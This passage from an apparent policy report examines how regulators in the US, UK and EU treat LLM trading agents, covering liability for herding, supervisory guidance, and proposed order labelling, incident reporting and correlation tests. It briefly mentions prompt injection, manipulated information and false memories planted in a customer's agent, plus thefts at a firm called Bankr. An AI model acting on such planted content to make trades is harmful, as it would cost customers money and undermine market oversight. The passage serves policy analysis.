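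Neither system has an obvious defendant when hundreds of agents sell at once. Each owner makes a genuine sale at the market price and sends no false signal. Competition law is hard to apply here because it generally requires an agreement or other coordination between companies. If a false headline set off the selling, the person who planted it is liable, but if the agents reacted only to a falling price, probably nobody is liable.

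### What supervisors and legislators have done

In the United States, the official position is that existing rules already apply. *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and points to Rule 3110, a binding rule that requires each broker to have a reasonable supervisory system. The accompanying advice on agents is not binding. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to track an agent's actions, restrict its behaviour and involve people in the process. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that it creates no new requirements.

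Law firms have nevertheless told brokers to take the guidance seriously. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that brokers and advisers who use agents without meaningful human review risk breaking existing rules. Both papers cover agents that a firm uses in its own business, so they do not settle what a broker owes a customer who connects her own agent.

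The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has taken a similar position in speeches. In March 2026 he described the agency's mandate as technology-neutral, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. Two months later, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He acknowledged that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopt the same tools. In the same speech he proposed new rules for blockchain markets but none for trading agents. He was speaking for himself, and his remarks do not bind the SEC.

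In a 23 June letter to Atkins, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) then asked how that principle applies when the customer brings the agent. Their 13 questions included whether an outside agent changes a broker's duties, when a developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC requires limits on funding, positions or order size. They also asked whether the SEC has assessed prompt injection, manipulated information and herding among agents trained on similar data. They urged the agency to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software that it withdrew in 2025.

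The letter asked the SEC to reply by 31 July, but it has no legal force, and its signatories belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August. The source is a personal blog, and the SEC may have replied privately.

The Bank of England has gone further in studying the market-wide risk. In April 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that it was testing for herding, and rejected the charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Its deputy governor returned to the subject in a speech on 29 June (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). Computer Weekly reports that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features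 of an agent's design cause herding.

Wang and Saxena describe the Bank as warning that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. The passages that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes from the speech are more cautious. In them, Breeden asked whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker for agents. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Her remarks create no new duties for British firms.

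International and EU bodies have mostly issued warnings and guidance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot make binding rules, warned in November 2024 that firms' use of the same models and data sources could make trading more correlated. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor AI in finance, including firms' dependence on a few suppliers. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions made by AI tools. That statement explains existing law, while MAR and the EU's algorithmic trading rules are binding. The EU's AI Act does not list share trading among its high-risk uses.

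### Existing rules or new duties

One argument for relying on existing rules is that the technology changes quickly, so a rule written for today's language models might not fit the systems that brokers use in five years. Atkins compares AI with the telegraph, the ticker and the electronic order book, each of which seemed at first to need a wholly new system of safeguards. Another argument is that general rules already cover much of the harm. Fraud is illegal whether its victim is a person or a program, and an American broker must apply its order controls under Rule 15c3-5 no matter who or what chose the trade.

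The weak point in this position is that it can be unclear who "deploys" an agent. If a broker provides the account, a developer provides the agent and the customer connects them, each can plausibly say that another deployed it. The SEC could settle much of this without a new law by stating which duties a broker keeps when it admits outside agents. Breeden is less confident that general rules will be enough. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports her view that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are still enough.

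Labeling orders from LLM agents is probably the cheapest new duty. EU trading venues already require members to flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm. A similar label for LLM agents could also record the model. Robinhood keeps agents in dedicated accounts, so it could label their orders easily, though it may not know which model an outside agent uses. Only supervisors should see the labels, because rivals could use them to predict the agents more easily.

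Incident reporting would help outsiders understand attacks and their effects. After the thefts at Bankr, outsiders could not establish how the second attack worked or how much customers lost. EU financial firms must already report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. But if someone plants a false memory in a customer's own agent, the broker's systems have not failed, and the broker may have nothing to report. A useful rule would have to cover harmful trades made through outside agents as well as faults in the broker's software. It would also have to set a minimum incident size, or supervisors would receive a report every time a customer blamed her agent for a bad trade.

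Tests of correlated behaviour address the case in which nobody is liable. Headline tests like Wang and Saxena's need few answers from each model, so cost is a small obstacle. Deciding what to test is harder, because customers' instructions can change how a model trades, as the mix of investor profiles did in the simulated market. A broker cannot see the agents at other brokers, but a supervisor that collected order labels from every broker could compare how agents actually traded during a sharp fall.
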